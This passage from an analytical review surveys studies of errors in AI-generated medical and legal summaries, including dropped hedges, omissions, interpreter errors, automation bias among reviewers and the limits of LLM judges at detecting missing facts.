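| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

The true rates could be well below these, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that highly. But the problem clearly persists in models newer than those Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Their advice to use Claude for summarising science also looks dated, since both Claude models did much worse here than OpenAI's.

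In one pattern in these reports, the systems combined separate findings into a conclusion that no document supported. This seems especially likely in chart summaries. A chart might contain one note about dizziness and another about a new blood-pressure drug, and a summary could join them as "dizziness caused by the new drug", even though the causal claim has no source in the chart.

None of these studies tested contracts or court files, so how often legal summaries drop a hedge is still unknown.

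### How an overstatement spreads

An overstatement becomes harder to detect once it enters the record. Suppose a scan report reads "possibly scarring" and a chart summary shortens this to "scarring". A doctor copies that into a letter, which joins the chart. The next summary draws on both the letter, which states scarring as fact, and the older report, which lists it only as a possibility. If the summary repeats the letter, checking it against that most recent source will find no error. Doctors also drop words like "possibly" when they copy notes by hand, so the error can spread without an LLM at every step.

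Belem and colleagues simulated part of this by having models paraphrase their own paraphrases. One of the Claude 4.5 models had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five. The total after five rounds would have been 67% if each round had independently raised the certainty of 20% of the remaining sentences. Some sentences had no hedge to lose, and others may have been easy to paraphrase without changing their certainty. Still, doubling is a bad result for a record that several systems may reword over a patient's lifetime.

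Errors can also enter before the scribe writes anything. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and Spanish-speaking patients or caregivers, with an interpreter who made 20 deliberate mistakes. Two commercial scribes processed recordings in August 2025, and 11 of the 20 mistakes appeared in one scribe's notes and 12 in the other's. When the interpreter changed "three months ago" to "more than three months ago", both scribes' notes gave the longer period.

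| Interpreter's mistake | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| In translating the patient | 8 of 10 carried into the note | 10 of 10 |
| In translating the clinician | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A clinician who spoke no Spanish would presumably have carried over all ten mistakes about the patient's words, so the scribes did no worse than such a clinician. Scribe A even recovered from the original Spanish some facts that had been lost, such as a child's wheezing.

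The more worrying notes contained denials the patient never made. One patient reported poor hearing and ringing in one ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and one scribe added that there were "no other hearing problems". In another consultation, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the red blood. The patient answered no, and both notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. A later doctor would have no reason to repeat the question. Rabotin and colleagues counted these unsupported denials as interpreter errors carried into the notes. Without them, the totals fall to 9 and 11. Either way, the percentages are rough because there were only 20 scripted mistakes.

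Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a woman who agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe. The urologist's letter to her family doctor stated that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. She found the error when she read the letter after kidney stone surgery in March, and feared it would affect her compensation claim for a workplace injury.

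The false claim of drug use was invented or misheard rather than overstated, but it is relevant here because the letter used it to explain a real symptom. A doctor who accepted the explanation might stop looking for another cause of the bleeding. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not determine how the claim had got there. The urologist thought dictation or transcription was probably to blame, so it is not certain that an LLM made the mistake.

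In the other case, the error went further. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His record contained a summary by an AI tool called Annie, which listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina and gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. A staff member had noticed the errors and started correcting them, but was distracted and saved the original version. The invitation was presumably based on that entry. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse became suspicious when the man told her he was not diabetic.

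In both cases the error was found because the patient knew it was wrong. Patients can notice when a summary lists a drug they have never taken or a disease they don't have, but they usually can't tell whether a radiologist wrote "scarring" or "possibly scarring".

### The case for plain claims

One objection is that busy readers need plain claims. A doctor with a few minutes for a chart wants to know what is wrong with the patient, and a lawyer's client wants to know whether a contract is enforceable. Hedges can also mislead. If all ten findings in a summary are "possible", the reader can't tell the likely ones from the unlikely ones and may ignore the word. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that general statements can make science easier to understand and are sometimes justified by the evidence.

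Some hedges carry no information, but radiologists' hedges usually do. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes them as deliberate and assigns each hedging phrase a probability according to its context. A summary that turns "probable" and "possible" into the same firm statement removes a distinction the radiologist meant to make. Keeping that distinction usually takes one word. "Possible fracture" is hardly slower to read than "fracture", and a doctor who reads it knows to order another scan before putting on a cast.

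A summary of a drug trial can't list every limit on the study's scope, so its writer has to choose the ones that bear on the reader's decision. If the reader is a doctor treating a 70-year-old, even a two-line summary should include the fact that the trial excluded people over 65. A summary can state a claim without qualification when the source does too.

### Prompts, settings and confidence labels

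Prompting has had mixed results so far in preventing overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a general request for accuracy increased overstatement, while telling models to work step by step made no significant difference. Belem and colleagues found that prompts reduced changes in certainty but did not eliminate them.

Singha Roy and colleagues had more success when they both gave the models the full cited documents and instructed them to calibrate their claims to the evidence. They supplied the documents because Luna had opened only 19% of those it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%.

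| Condition | Luna: materially overstated | Sonnet 5: materially overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Calibration instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

A chart summariser usually receives at least some of the notes in full, so the third row is probably closest to its situation. If so, explicit instructions about certainty are a simple change that could halve the problem. The revised reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals, which a hospital may not welcome, but most of the added length seems to have come from reading the documents. For Luna, adding the instructions made the reports shorter.

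Changing the model's settings is a less reliable fix. Temperature controls how random each word choice is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, and they recommend low settings for important work. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word and is nearly the same as zero temperature, increased overstatement. They tested different models and measured certainty rather than scope, so both results may be right. A hospital would have to test the setting on its own system.

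Confidence labels, which researchers have tested with physicians, add a rating beside a sentence without changing it. They need careful wording, because "Fracture (95% confidence)" could mean that the patient very probably has a fracture, or only that the report very probably mentions one. If the radiologist wrote "possible fracture", the second meaning could be accurate while the first is badly wrong, and a doctor in a hurry will probably assume the first. Quoting the radiologist's phrase avoids the ambiguity.

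## Whether professionals notice the errors

Professionals catch some errors in AI drafts but miss many, depending heavily on the kind of error. In one study, primary care physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts they reviewed. In a children's emergency department, clinicians removed most of the unsupported claims a model had added but left most of the abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Clinicians who were asked to look for omissions found about half. These studies are small, and most can't show how many mistakes the same people would have made without AI.

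### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

Before LLMs, incorrect computer output had already led clinicians to accept false diagnoses and to miss disease. In one study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect prompts from cancer-detection software led image readers to miss cancers they had found unaided.

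A summary can lead doctors to follow wrong advice or to miss something it did not flag. For example, a doctor might copy a wrong warfarin dose from the summary, or prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient because the summary doesn't mention the allergy.

The clearest measurement of people following wrong advice comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

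| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, correct suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether or not it was labeled as AI advice. A colleague's faulty summary might therefore mislead a doctor about as badly as a model's.

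A doctor shows automation bias by accepting a summary despite a reason to doubt it, such as a patient who insists on a different dose. Relying on a source that is usually right is not in itself a bias. Doctors don't repeat the laboratory's blood tests, and they would treat fewer patients if they did. If a summary reports 97 of 100 facts correctly and a doctor skimming the same chart gets 90 right, the doctor who trusts the summary ends up with three errors instead of ten.

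Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular fact is right. Summaries that are nearly always right about diagnoses could still often be wrong about allergies. Opening the allergy list takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing before prescribing, even if the summaries are rarely wrong overall.

### Patient messages with planted errors

A planted-error study puts known errors into AI drafts and counts how many reviewers correct them. Biro and colleagues, who also audited AI scribes, published one in 2025 on replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics. Each physician reviewed 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained an error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four:

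- a misspelled drug name
- outdated guidance on Covid-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error or corrected it inadequately, according to Epocrates. Only one physician addressed all four errors. Between seven and nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. That leaves roughly four to eight who edited the draft but did not adequately correct the error, so edits don't necessarily mean that a physician has checked the draft.

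Nineteen of the 20 physicians had just sent a message containing an error. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) called the drafts safe to use, and at least 14 of those 15 had sent such a message.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors such as a wrong drug name. Both rates were low, between roughly a quarter and a third. This does not show that doctors will catch a missing fact in a chart summary as easily as a wrong one, because the omissions in this study were missing advice. The physicians had the parent's message describing the child's symptoms alongside the draft, and their training covered what to do about such symptoms. A summary that leaves out an old penicillin reaction may give the reader no clue that anything is missing.

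Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch, because reviewers would see errors less often. This is plausible, but the study could not test it because every physician received four erroneous drafts out of 18. A test would need to vary the error rate between groups.

Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the study cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing a reply from scratch, though some probably would have. The result is strong evidence that review does not reliably catch errors, but much weaker evidence that patients would be safer without the drafts.

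### Wrong advice to physicians trained in AI

Training alone does not seem to be enough for professionals to notice the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

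| Outcome | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three altered ones, the reasoning score on those three fell by about 28 points.

Qazi and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole drop to automation bias. The comparison group had good advice, which presumably helped. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked that help and might have scored lower as a result. A third group with no AI would have separated the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. The study also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem without removing it.

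The mammography and diagnosis experiments tested advice, not summaries. Someone given a wrong diagnosis can still use the scan or case description to reach a different answer, but someone who reads only a faulty summary may reason well from the wrong facts. However, a clinician checking a scribe's note of their own consultation may spot a false statement more easily than a false diagnosis.

Doctors may also defer less in real consultations than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial in which researchers tried to distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of physicians who did not. They did barely better than chance, which they call "compelling evidence" that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's text. This is somewhat reassuring but reveals little about whether physicians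 notice errors. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly the ones physicians would have reached anyway, the notes would look alike even if physicians had accepted every one.

### Errors that survived in discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the closest test of this question, a study reported in an October 2026 preprint. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. One group's discharge documents came from the usual templates. For the other group, an LLM running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft and a clinician edited it. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them in the LLM group.

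Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The researchers compared errors in the drafts with the final versions, which makes this much more informative than a count of edits:

| Error in the LLM's drafts | Number | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The title of Yesil's article is accurate about the abbreviations but unfair about the additions, because the clinicians removed most of those. An invented symptom probably stands out to someone who has just treated the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look like harmless tidying. For example, "RA" after an oxygen reading usually means "room air", but a model could expand it to "rheumatoid arthritis". A doctor who already knows what the reading meant may miss the error, and the next doctor may then believe the child has rheumatoid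 arthritis.

Twenty errors remained in 58 documents, about one for every three patients. Reviewers rated no discrepancy in either group's final records as seriously consequential, but 58 records are too few to rule out rare serious errors. If 5% of AI-assisted records contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would still contain none about one time in 20.

Yesil's trial also took place at a single hospital, and 36 of the 153 children are missing from the analysis. Families in both groups understood their discharge instructions about equally well. Yesil gives no figure for omissions, so even this trial doesn't show how often clinicians restored facts that the model had dropped.

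### Whether editing improves the draft

Missing some errors does not make review useless. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, had 17 eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital write discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Eight edited an LLM's drafts and nine wrote without it. Specialists who did not know how each document had come about rated its quality out of 10:

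| Document | Unedited LLM draft | Doctor alone | Doctor editing the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The edited documents scored highest for both types, although for discharge summaries the advantage over doctors working alone was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Editing clearly improved the raw drafts a lot. But a single specialist rated all the documents for each case, and a rating out of 10 does not show how many errors remained. The hospital had also chosen a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, partly for speed, so the drafts may have had more obvious faults than a better model's would.

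Editing can also remove useful content. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 patients. Their edited notes scored higher for completeness than the notes they wrote by hand (4.23 versus 4.03 out of 5) but lower than the unedited LLM drafts (4.34). The physicians may have cut unnecessary material or some facts that mattered.

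Clinicians editing AI scribes' drafts often change names, drug doses and details of tests, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*. This suggests that at least some of them check the facts. However, a record of edits leaves out the errors they missed, so a hospital cannot tell from a low count whether the drafts were accurate or the clinician was careless.

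### Looking for omissions on purpose

Bedi and colleagues directly measured how well clinicians find omissions. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. They highlighted important source content missing from the summary, then edited the summary. In about half the reviews, software marked source sentences that the summary had probably left out.

The clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions without the software and 60.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper emphasises a larger rise, to 79.0%, but that figure also counts omissions that the software marked and the clinician did not highlight. Clinicians may also leave a marked omission uncorrected in the summary. A model's check of the edited summaries showed that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the software.

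Busy clinicians may find fewer than 50.4% of omissions in practice. These three knew they were looking for missing content, had the source in front of them and spent over 11 minutes on each review. At NYU, clinicians spent about three minutes on a patient's entire chart before a visit. But GPT-5 had decided which omissions counted, and the three clinicians may have passed over some because they thought the facts unimportant. They might therefore have found more than half of the omissions that could change a decision.

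### Trials of tools in use

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool built by Duke University's health service saves time without lowering the quality of the work. Scout searches patients' records and summarises the results, linking every claim to the passage it came from. Twenty staff from seven specialties, including doctors, nurses and transplant coordinators, each completed a realistic task, such as preparing a case for a cancer meeting, for ten patients. They used Scout for five patients and the ordinary record system for the other five, in random order.

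Scout reduced the typical time per case from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, and staff found the work less demanding. Senior physicians, who did not know which cases had involved Scout, scored each result from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to half a point, and Scout met that standard on all three measures.

This is good evidence that such a tool can save time without a large fall in average quality, but we can learn little from it about whether people notice errors. The researchers planted no errors, and if Scout made few mistakes, staff could have copied its answers unchecked and still scored well. Rare failures can also be hard to see in an average. If one result in 20 fell from 9 to 3, the average would drop by only 0.3 points.

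The researchers also told participants to verify their work, which encouraged more checking than an ordinary clinic does. They did not measure patient harm, and a trial with 20 participants would have been far too small to detect it.

UCLA's trial of Epic's chart summaries is larger, with 284 clinicians over 90 days, but its main outcome is how demanding clinicians say their work is. The registry entry, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, also lists time spent in the record system, job fulfilment, satisfaction, productivity and patients' ratings of their care. It does not list the accuracy of the summaries or harm to patients. Patients' ratings come closest to measuring safety, but a patient is unlikely to know that the doctor never saw an old test result.

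| Trial | Time | Workload | Accuracy | Patient harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UCLA | Yes | Yes | No | No |

These are sensible outcomes to measure for a hospital deciding whether clinicians will benefit from a tool. But a clinician who reads a fluent summary and skips the notes will also report less work and spend less time in the chart. The UCLA trial did not measure accuracy, so its results cannot distinguish that clinician from one who found the right information faster.

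### Errors left after review

The number of faulty summaries that remain after review depends on how many contain an error and how many of those the reviewer misses:

$$R = N \times e \times m$$

In Stanford's hospital pilot, 25% of summaries had an omission. If reviewers miss 70% of those, roughly the rate in the patient-message study, then 175 of every 1,000 summaries still have an omission after review (1,000 × 0.25 × 0.70).

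The answer changes a great deal with other published rates. This table gives the number left per 1,000:

| Share with an omission | Reviewers miss 50% | Reviewers miss 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (scribe notes at UC Davis) | 90 | 126 |
| 25% (hospital summaries at Stanford) | 125 | 175 |
| 47% (emergency summaries at UCSF) | 235 | 329 |

Even the cell that looks right is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different people doing different work. The 70% comes from family doctors reviewing short messages, and half the planted errors weren't omissions. The miss rate also depends heavily on the type of error. In the emergency department, it was 18% for unsupported additions and 73% for wrong abbreviations.

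The 25% counts only the omissions that Stanford's physicians reported, so it depends on how many they noticed. If they too had missed 70% of the summaries with an omission, the true share would be 25 ÷ 0.30, or about 83%. A share that high is plausible, because reviewers working from OmitEHR's lists of candidates confirmed omissions in nearly all of the same model's summaries. The figure of 175 could therefore be much too low.

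But that figure probably overstates the number of dangerous summaries. Stanford's physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of their 100 summaries. If the other 12 all contained potentially harmful errors and reviewers missed 70% of those, 84 summaries per 1,000 would still contain such errors, many of which would never hurt anyone.

Instead of guessing, a hospital could save each draft and its signed version, then have independent clinicians compare a sample of both with the record. The emergency department study did something similar for additions and abbreviations, and the same method would work for omissions.

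### Lawyers and judges

Researchers do not appear to have planted errors in AI summaries to test whether lawyers or judges notice them, although an obscure study may exist. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys legal AI studies of model hallucinations, errors in commercial research tools, preferences between AI and human answers, and citation checking. None measures whether lawyers notice errors in summaries. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a tool that points out omissions and unsupported claims to people checking summaries of testimony, so at least some developers regard unaided checking as a problem.

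The closest legal experiment, reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), tested recommendations from an assistant built for a Los Angeles court that handles debt claims. A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, but must first check that the creditor has met certain requirements. The assistant, based on GPT-4.1, gives a yes-or-no recommendation on each requirement and quotes the evidence from the case file.

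Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Those who had it answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often and spent 26% less time on each requirement. One question was whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. Students alone answered it correctly 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and students with the assistant 88%.

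Worledge and colleagues also separated over-reliance from appropriate reliance, which most of the medical studies could not do. They counted it as over-reliance when students accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that students without the assistant had judged correctly, and as appropriate reliance when students accepted a correct recommendation on a case that unassisted students had got wrong. Students sometimes over-relied on the assistant, but they caught most of its mistakes, and the benefit of its correct recommendations outweighed the harm from its wrong ones.

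This is the most encouraging result for human review in either profession, but the students' task was easier than reading a summary. They had a checklist of narrow questions, a quotation for each answer and up to ten minutes per case. Court staff spend an average of about four minutes on a file of about 55 pages. The students had also just completed 80 minutes of training on exactly these requirements.

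Court staff miss errors without AI too. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough to require rejection, all of which the court had granted. An AI tool that makes mistakes could still improve on that record, which is a good reason to compare AI-assisted review with current court review rather than with error-free review.

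A 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues tested AI summaries and AI highlighting with 206 law students reading legal complaints. Highlighting the original text reduced the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. That is a reason to prefer highlighting for this task, but the experiment measured the quality of the students' work and did not test how many planted errors they would catch.

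The Home Office pilot doesn't show whether decision-makers would notice errors, because specialists first screened out the summaries they considered faulty.

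## Why checking a summary rarely reveals what is missing

A doctor who doubts the line "warfarin 5 mg" in a chart summary can look up the dose. If the summary leaves out the patient's reaction to penicillin, there is no line to doubt. The general argument has four steps:

1. Someone who has only the summary can test only the statements in it.
2. An omitted fact is not among those statements.
3. To notice that it is missing, the reviewer has to know about it from somewhere else, usually the source record.
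4. Getting that knowledge from the record takes the reading time that the summary was meant to save.

*From Process to Evidence*, published in July 2026, makes this argument about documents that lawyers draft with AI. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation or a misstated holding against a legal database. But nothing in the draft points to a controlling case that the model missed, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. The paper concludes that reviewing the output cannot discharge a lawyer's duty, "even in principle".

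That conclusion is slightly too strong, because it holds fully only for a reviewer who knows nothing beyond the text. In the paper's own example, a New York judge named filings that ignore controlling appellate decisions as a major problem with AI drafting. The judge could spot these omissions without redoing the research, because judges know which decisions bind their court.

### What reviewers already know

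Some omissions leave traces in the text. A sentence may break off, or a summary may list warfarin but no condition that would explain it. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a careful reader could detect from the report alone. They caught an average of 61.8%, with a range of 42% to 92%.

Professional training also helps readers notice omissions, which may be why the physicians in Biro and colleagues' message study caught missing advice about as often as wrong facts. But a physician can't know from training that a particular patient once reacted to penicillin.

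A clinician who was present at a consultation has that kind of knowledge. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, included 141 who used AI scribes. Of these, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the notes, and 41% corrected nearly all their notes. Many GPs therefore do check, but the survey couldn't measure what they missed. Some also reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room (38%) or the patient's history was complex (35%), and those consultations are probably the hardest to remember in full.

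A lawyer who has spent a month on a case can similarly spot a missing exception. However, access to the source doesn't guarantee that a reader will notice what is missing. The clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues had the source open and highlighted only about half of the omissions.

The argument is strongest for a doctor who reads a chart summary before meeting a new patient. The doctor can still look up an allergy quickly, but searching for a fact they haven't thought of takes a long time.

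### Language models as checkers

Models are much better at noticing wrong content than missing content, both in the Korean court benchmark and in other research. An LLM judge can read a long record in seconds, so it would save most of the work of checking for omissions if it noticed them reliably.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed items and false reports. When the task was instead to find lines inserted from *Harry Potter*, the three models tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on computer code.

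Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism they use to relate pieces of text to one another, has nothing to act on at a gap. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation, but the marker also shows the model where to look. Scores also depended on the material. Claude got 96% on number sequences but only 40% on code. Newer models may do better, since all those tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. Ordinary software can find a deleted line by comparing two copies, but this doesn't work on a summary, which rewords almost everything.

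*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Larger models were better at both judging items and listing them unaided, but listing never caught up with judging. The paper also points out that a review that mostly removes errors makes a list less complete. This could easily happen to summaries, because a reviewer who deletes every doubtful sentence and adds nothing leaves the original omissions in place and may create new ones.

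### A benchmark of 500 clinical notes

To test LLM judges on clinical notes, Fox and colleagues needed notes in which a particular fact was certainly missing. Public collections pair recorded or simulated consultations with notes by clinicians, and researchers often treat these reference notes as the correct answer. Fox's team had a model audit 98 of them against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, one that could change how a reader understood or managed the patient. The British notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the American notes 7.1.

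Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, in the British notes. Some notes also dropped hedges. For example, "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

The audit doesn't show that all 98 notes were bad. One model did the auditing under a strict standard, and the British notes were terse by design, so clinicians probably left out many of the missing facts on purpose. The audit is more damaging to studies that use such notes as an answer key, because an AI summary loses no marks for omitting an allergy that the clinician also omitted. OmitEHR learned what matters from clinicians' summaries, so it could have the same gaps.

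Fox's team therefore listed the facts in each transcript, used the list to repair the reference note, and made copies of the repaired note, each with one planted error. This produced 500 pairs of notes. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202. The main results cover 495 of the pairs.

The team tested eight versions of an LLM judge. The versions differed in whether the judge had to check for completeness as well as accuracy, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often the judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting as half:

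$$D = P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{clean}})$$

A judge that guesses scores 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

A hospital has no complete copy of the same note to compare with, so it also matters how often a judge flags a single note correctly. The version of the judge that flagged the most omissions caught 42.3% of the notes that had one, but it also flagged 32.1% of the complete notes. The versions that gave scores raised few false alarms but caught at most 8.3% of the notes with omissions.

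Rewording the prompt or optimising it with software helped little. The judges ran without extended reasoning, so these results probably understate what current models can do. Letting one judge reason at length raised its omission score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of pairs. A Gemini judge caught about 20% of omissions, with false alarms on about 2% of complete notes. In both cases, the gap between detecting wrong content and detecting missing content remained.

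### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the judge listed the facts in the transcript and checked whether each one was in the note, instead of answering the open question "Is anything missing?" Fox and colleagues did this in two ways, with a pipeline and with a single prompt. The pipeline uses separate steps to list the facts, grade their importance and look for each one, and it flags a note if a critical fact is absent. With the single prompt, one model lists and checks the facts and then scores the note, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

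| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission, flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission, flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes, flagged (false alarms) | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

Judging each fact separately seems to matter more than having the list. When an ordinary judge had the list but still gave one overall score, the improvement was only about a third as large.

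The pipeline and the single prompt both still missed most omissions. They did worst when a note had lost the main statement of a fact but still mentioned it elsewhere, such as when an allergy appeared only under past hospital stays. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

Real notes were also harder to judge. On 261 notes from the team's scribe census, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which the census had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt's rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital would therefore have to set the cut-off using its own notes.

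The benchmark may favour these methods because Fox's team built it the same way, by listing facts from transcripts. To check this, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had reached which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. That is reassuring, but ten notes is a small sample and the physician was one of the paper's authors.

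*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* applies the same idea to testimony. Its prototype extracts facts from a deposition, each with page and line numbers, and marks each one as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer then decides which facts to add. The prototype also checks citations. In one example, a summary valued a "life insurance policy" at $10 million, but the cited testimony supported only the amount, not the type of policy.

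The nine transcripts in the demonstration averaged about 3,760 lines, or roughly 150 pages at the usual 25 lines a page. The researchers did not test the tool with lawyers, so nobody knows whether it would help them find important omissions or show them too many trivial ones. The list also comes from a model, so it will leave out any fact the model overlooks in the transcript.

These lists are much less useful for long documents. To catch about 90% of omissions, Bedi and colleagues' software had to mark 26% of the source sentences in radiology reports and 29% in consultations, but 62% to 72% in longer records and research articles. Even then, it missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

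### Links from claims to sources

Many tools, including Duke's Scout, link each claim in a summary to the passage it came from. These links work well for catching fabrications. If a summary lists "former smoker", the reader can follow the link and find that the note never mentions smoking.

However, each link is attached to a claim in the summary, so an omitted fact has no link. A reader who follows every link sees only the passages behind those claims. At Mount Sinai, Epic's tool used about 6% of a patient's notes on average, so a reader could check every link without opening the rest.

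Links sometimes reveal an omission by accident. In the software contract whose summary left out the exceptions to the liability cap, a link to the cap would lead to clause 14.2, which begins with the exceptions. A manager who read the whole clause would see them, but the link would not lead the manager to an exception forty pages away.

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) tested summaries that included references to the source notes. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients' heart failure history, sometimes with a summary and sometimes with the record alone.

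| | Summary and record | Record alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.45 minutes | 10.30 minutes |
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 88.1% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Physicians with a summary relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, and they valued the references. Those who relied on it more finished faster, but that may be because physicians relied on it more for easier patients.

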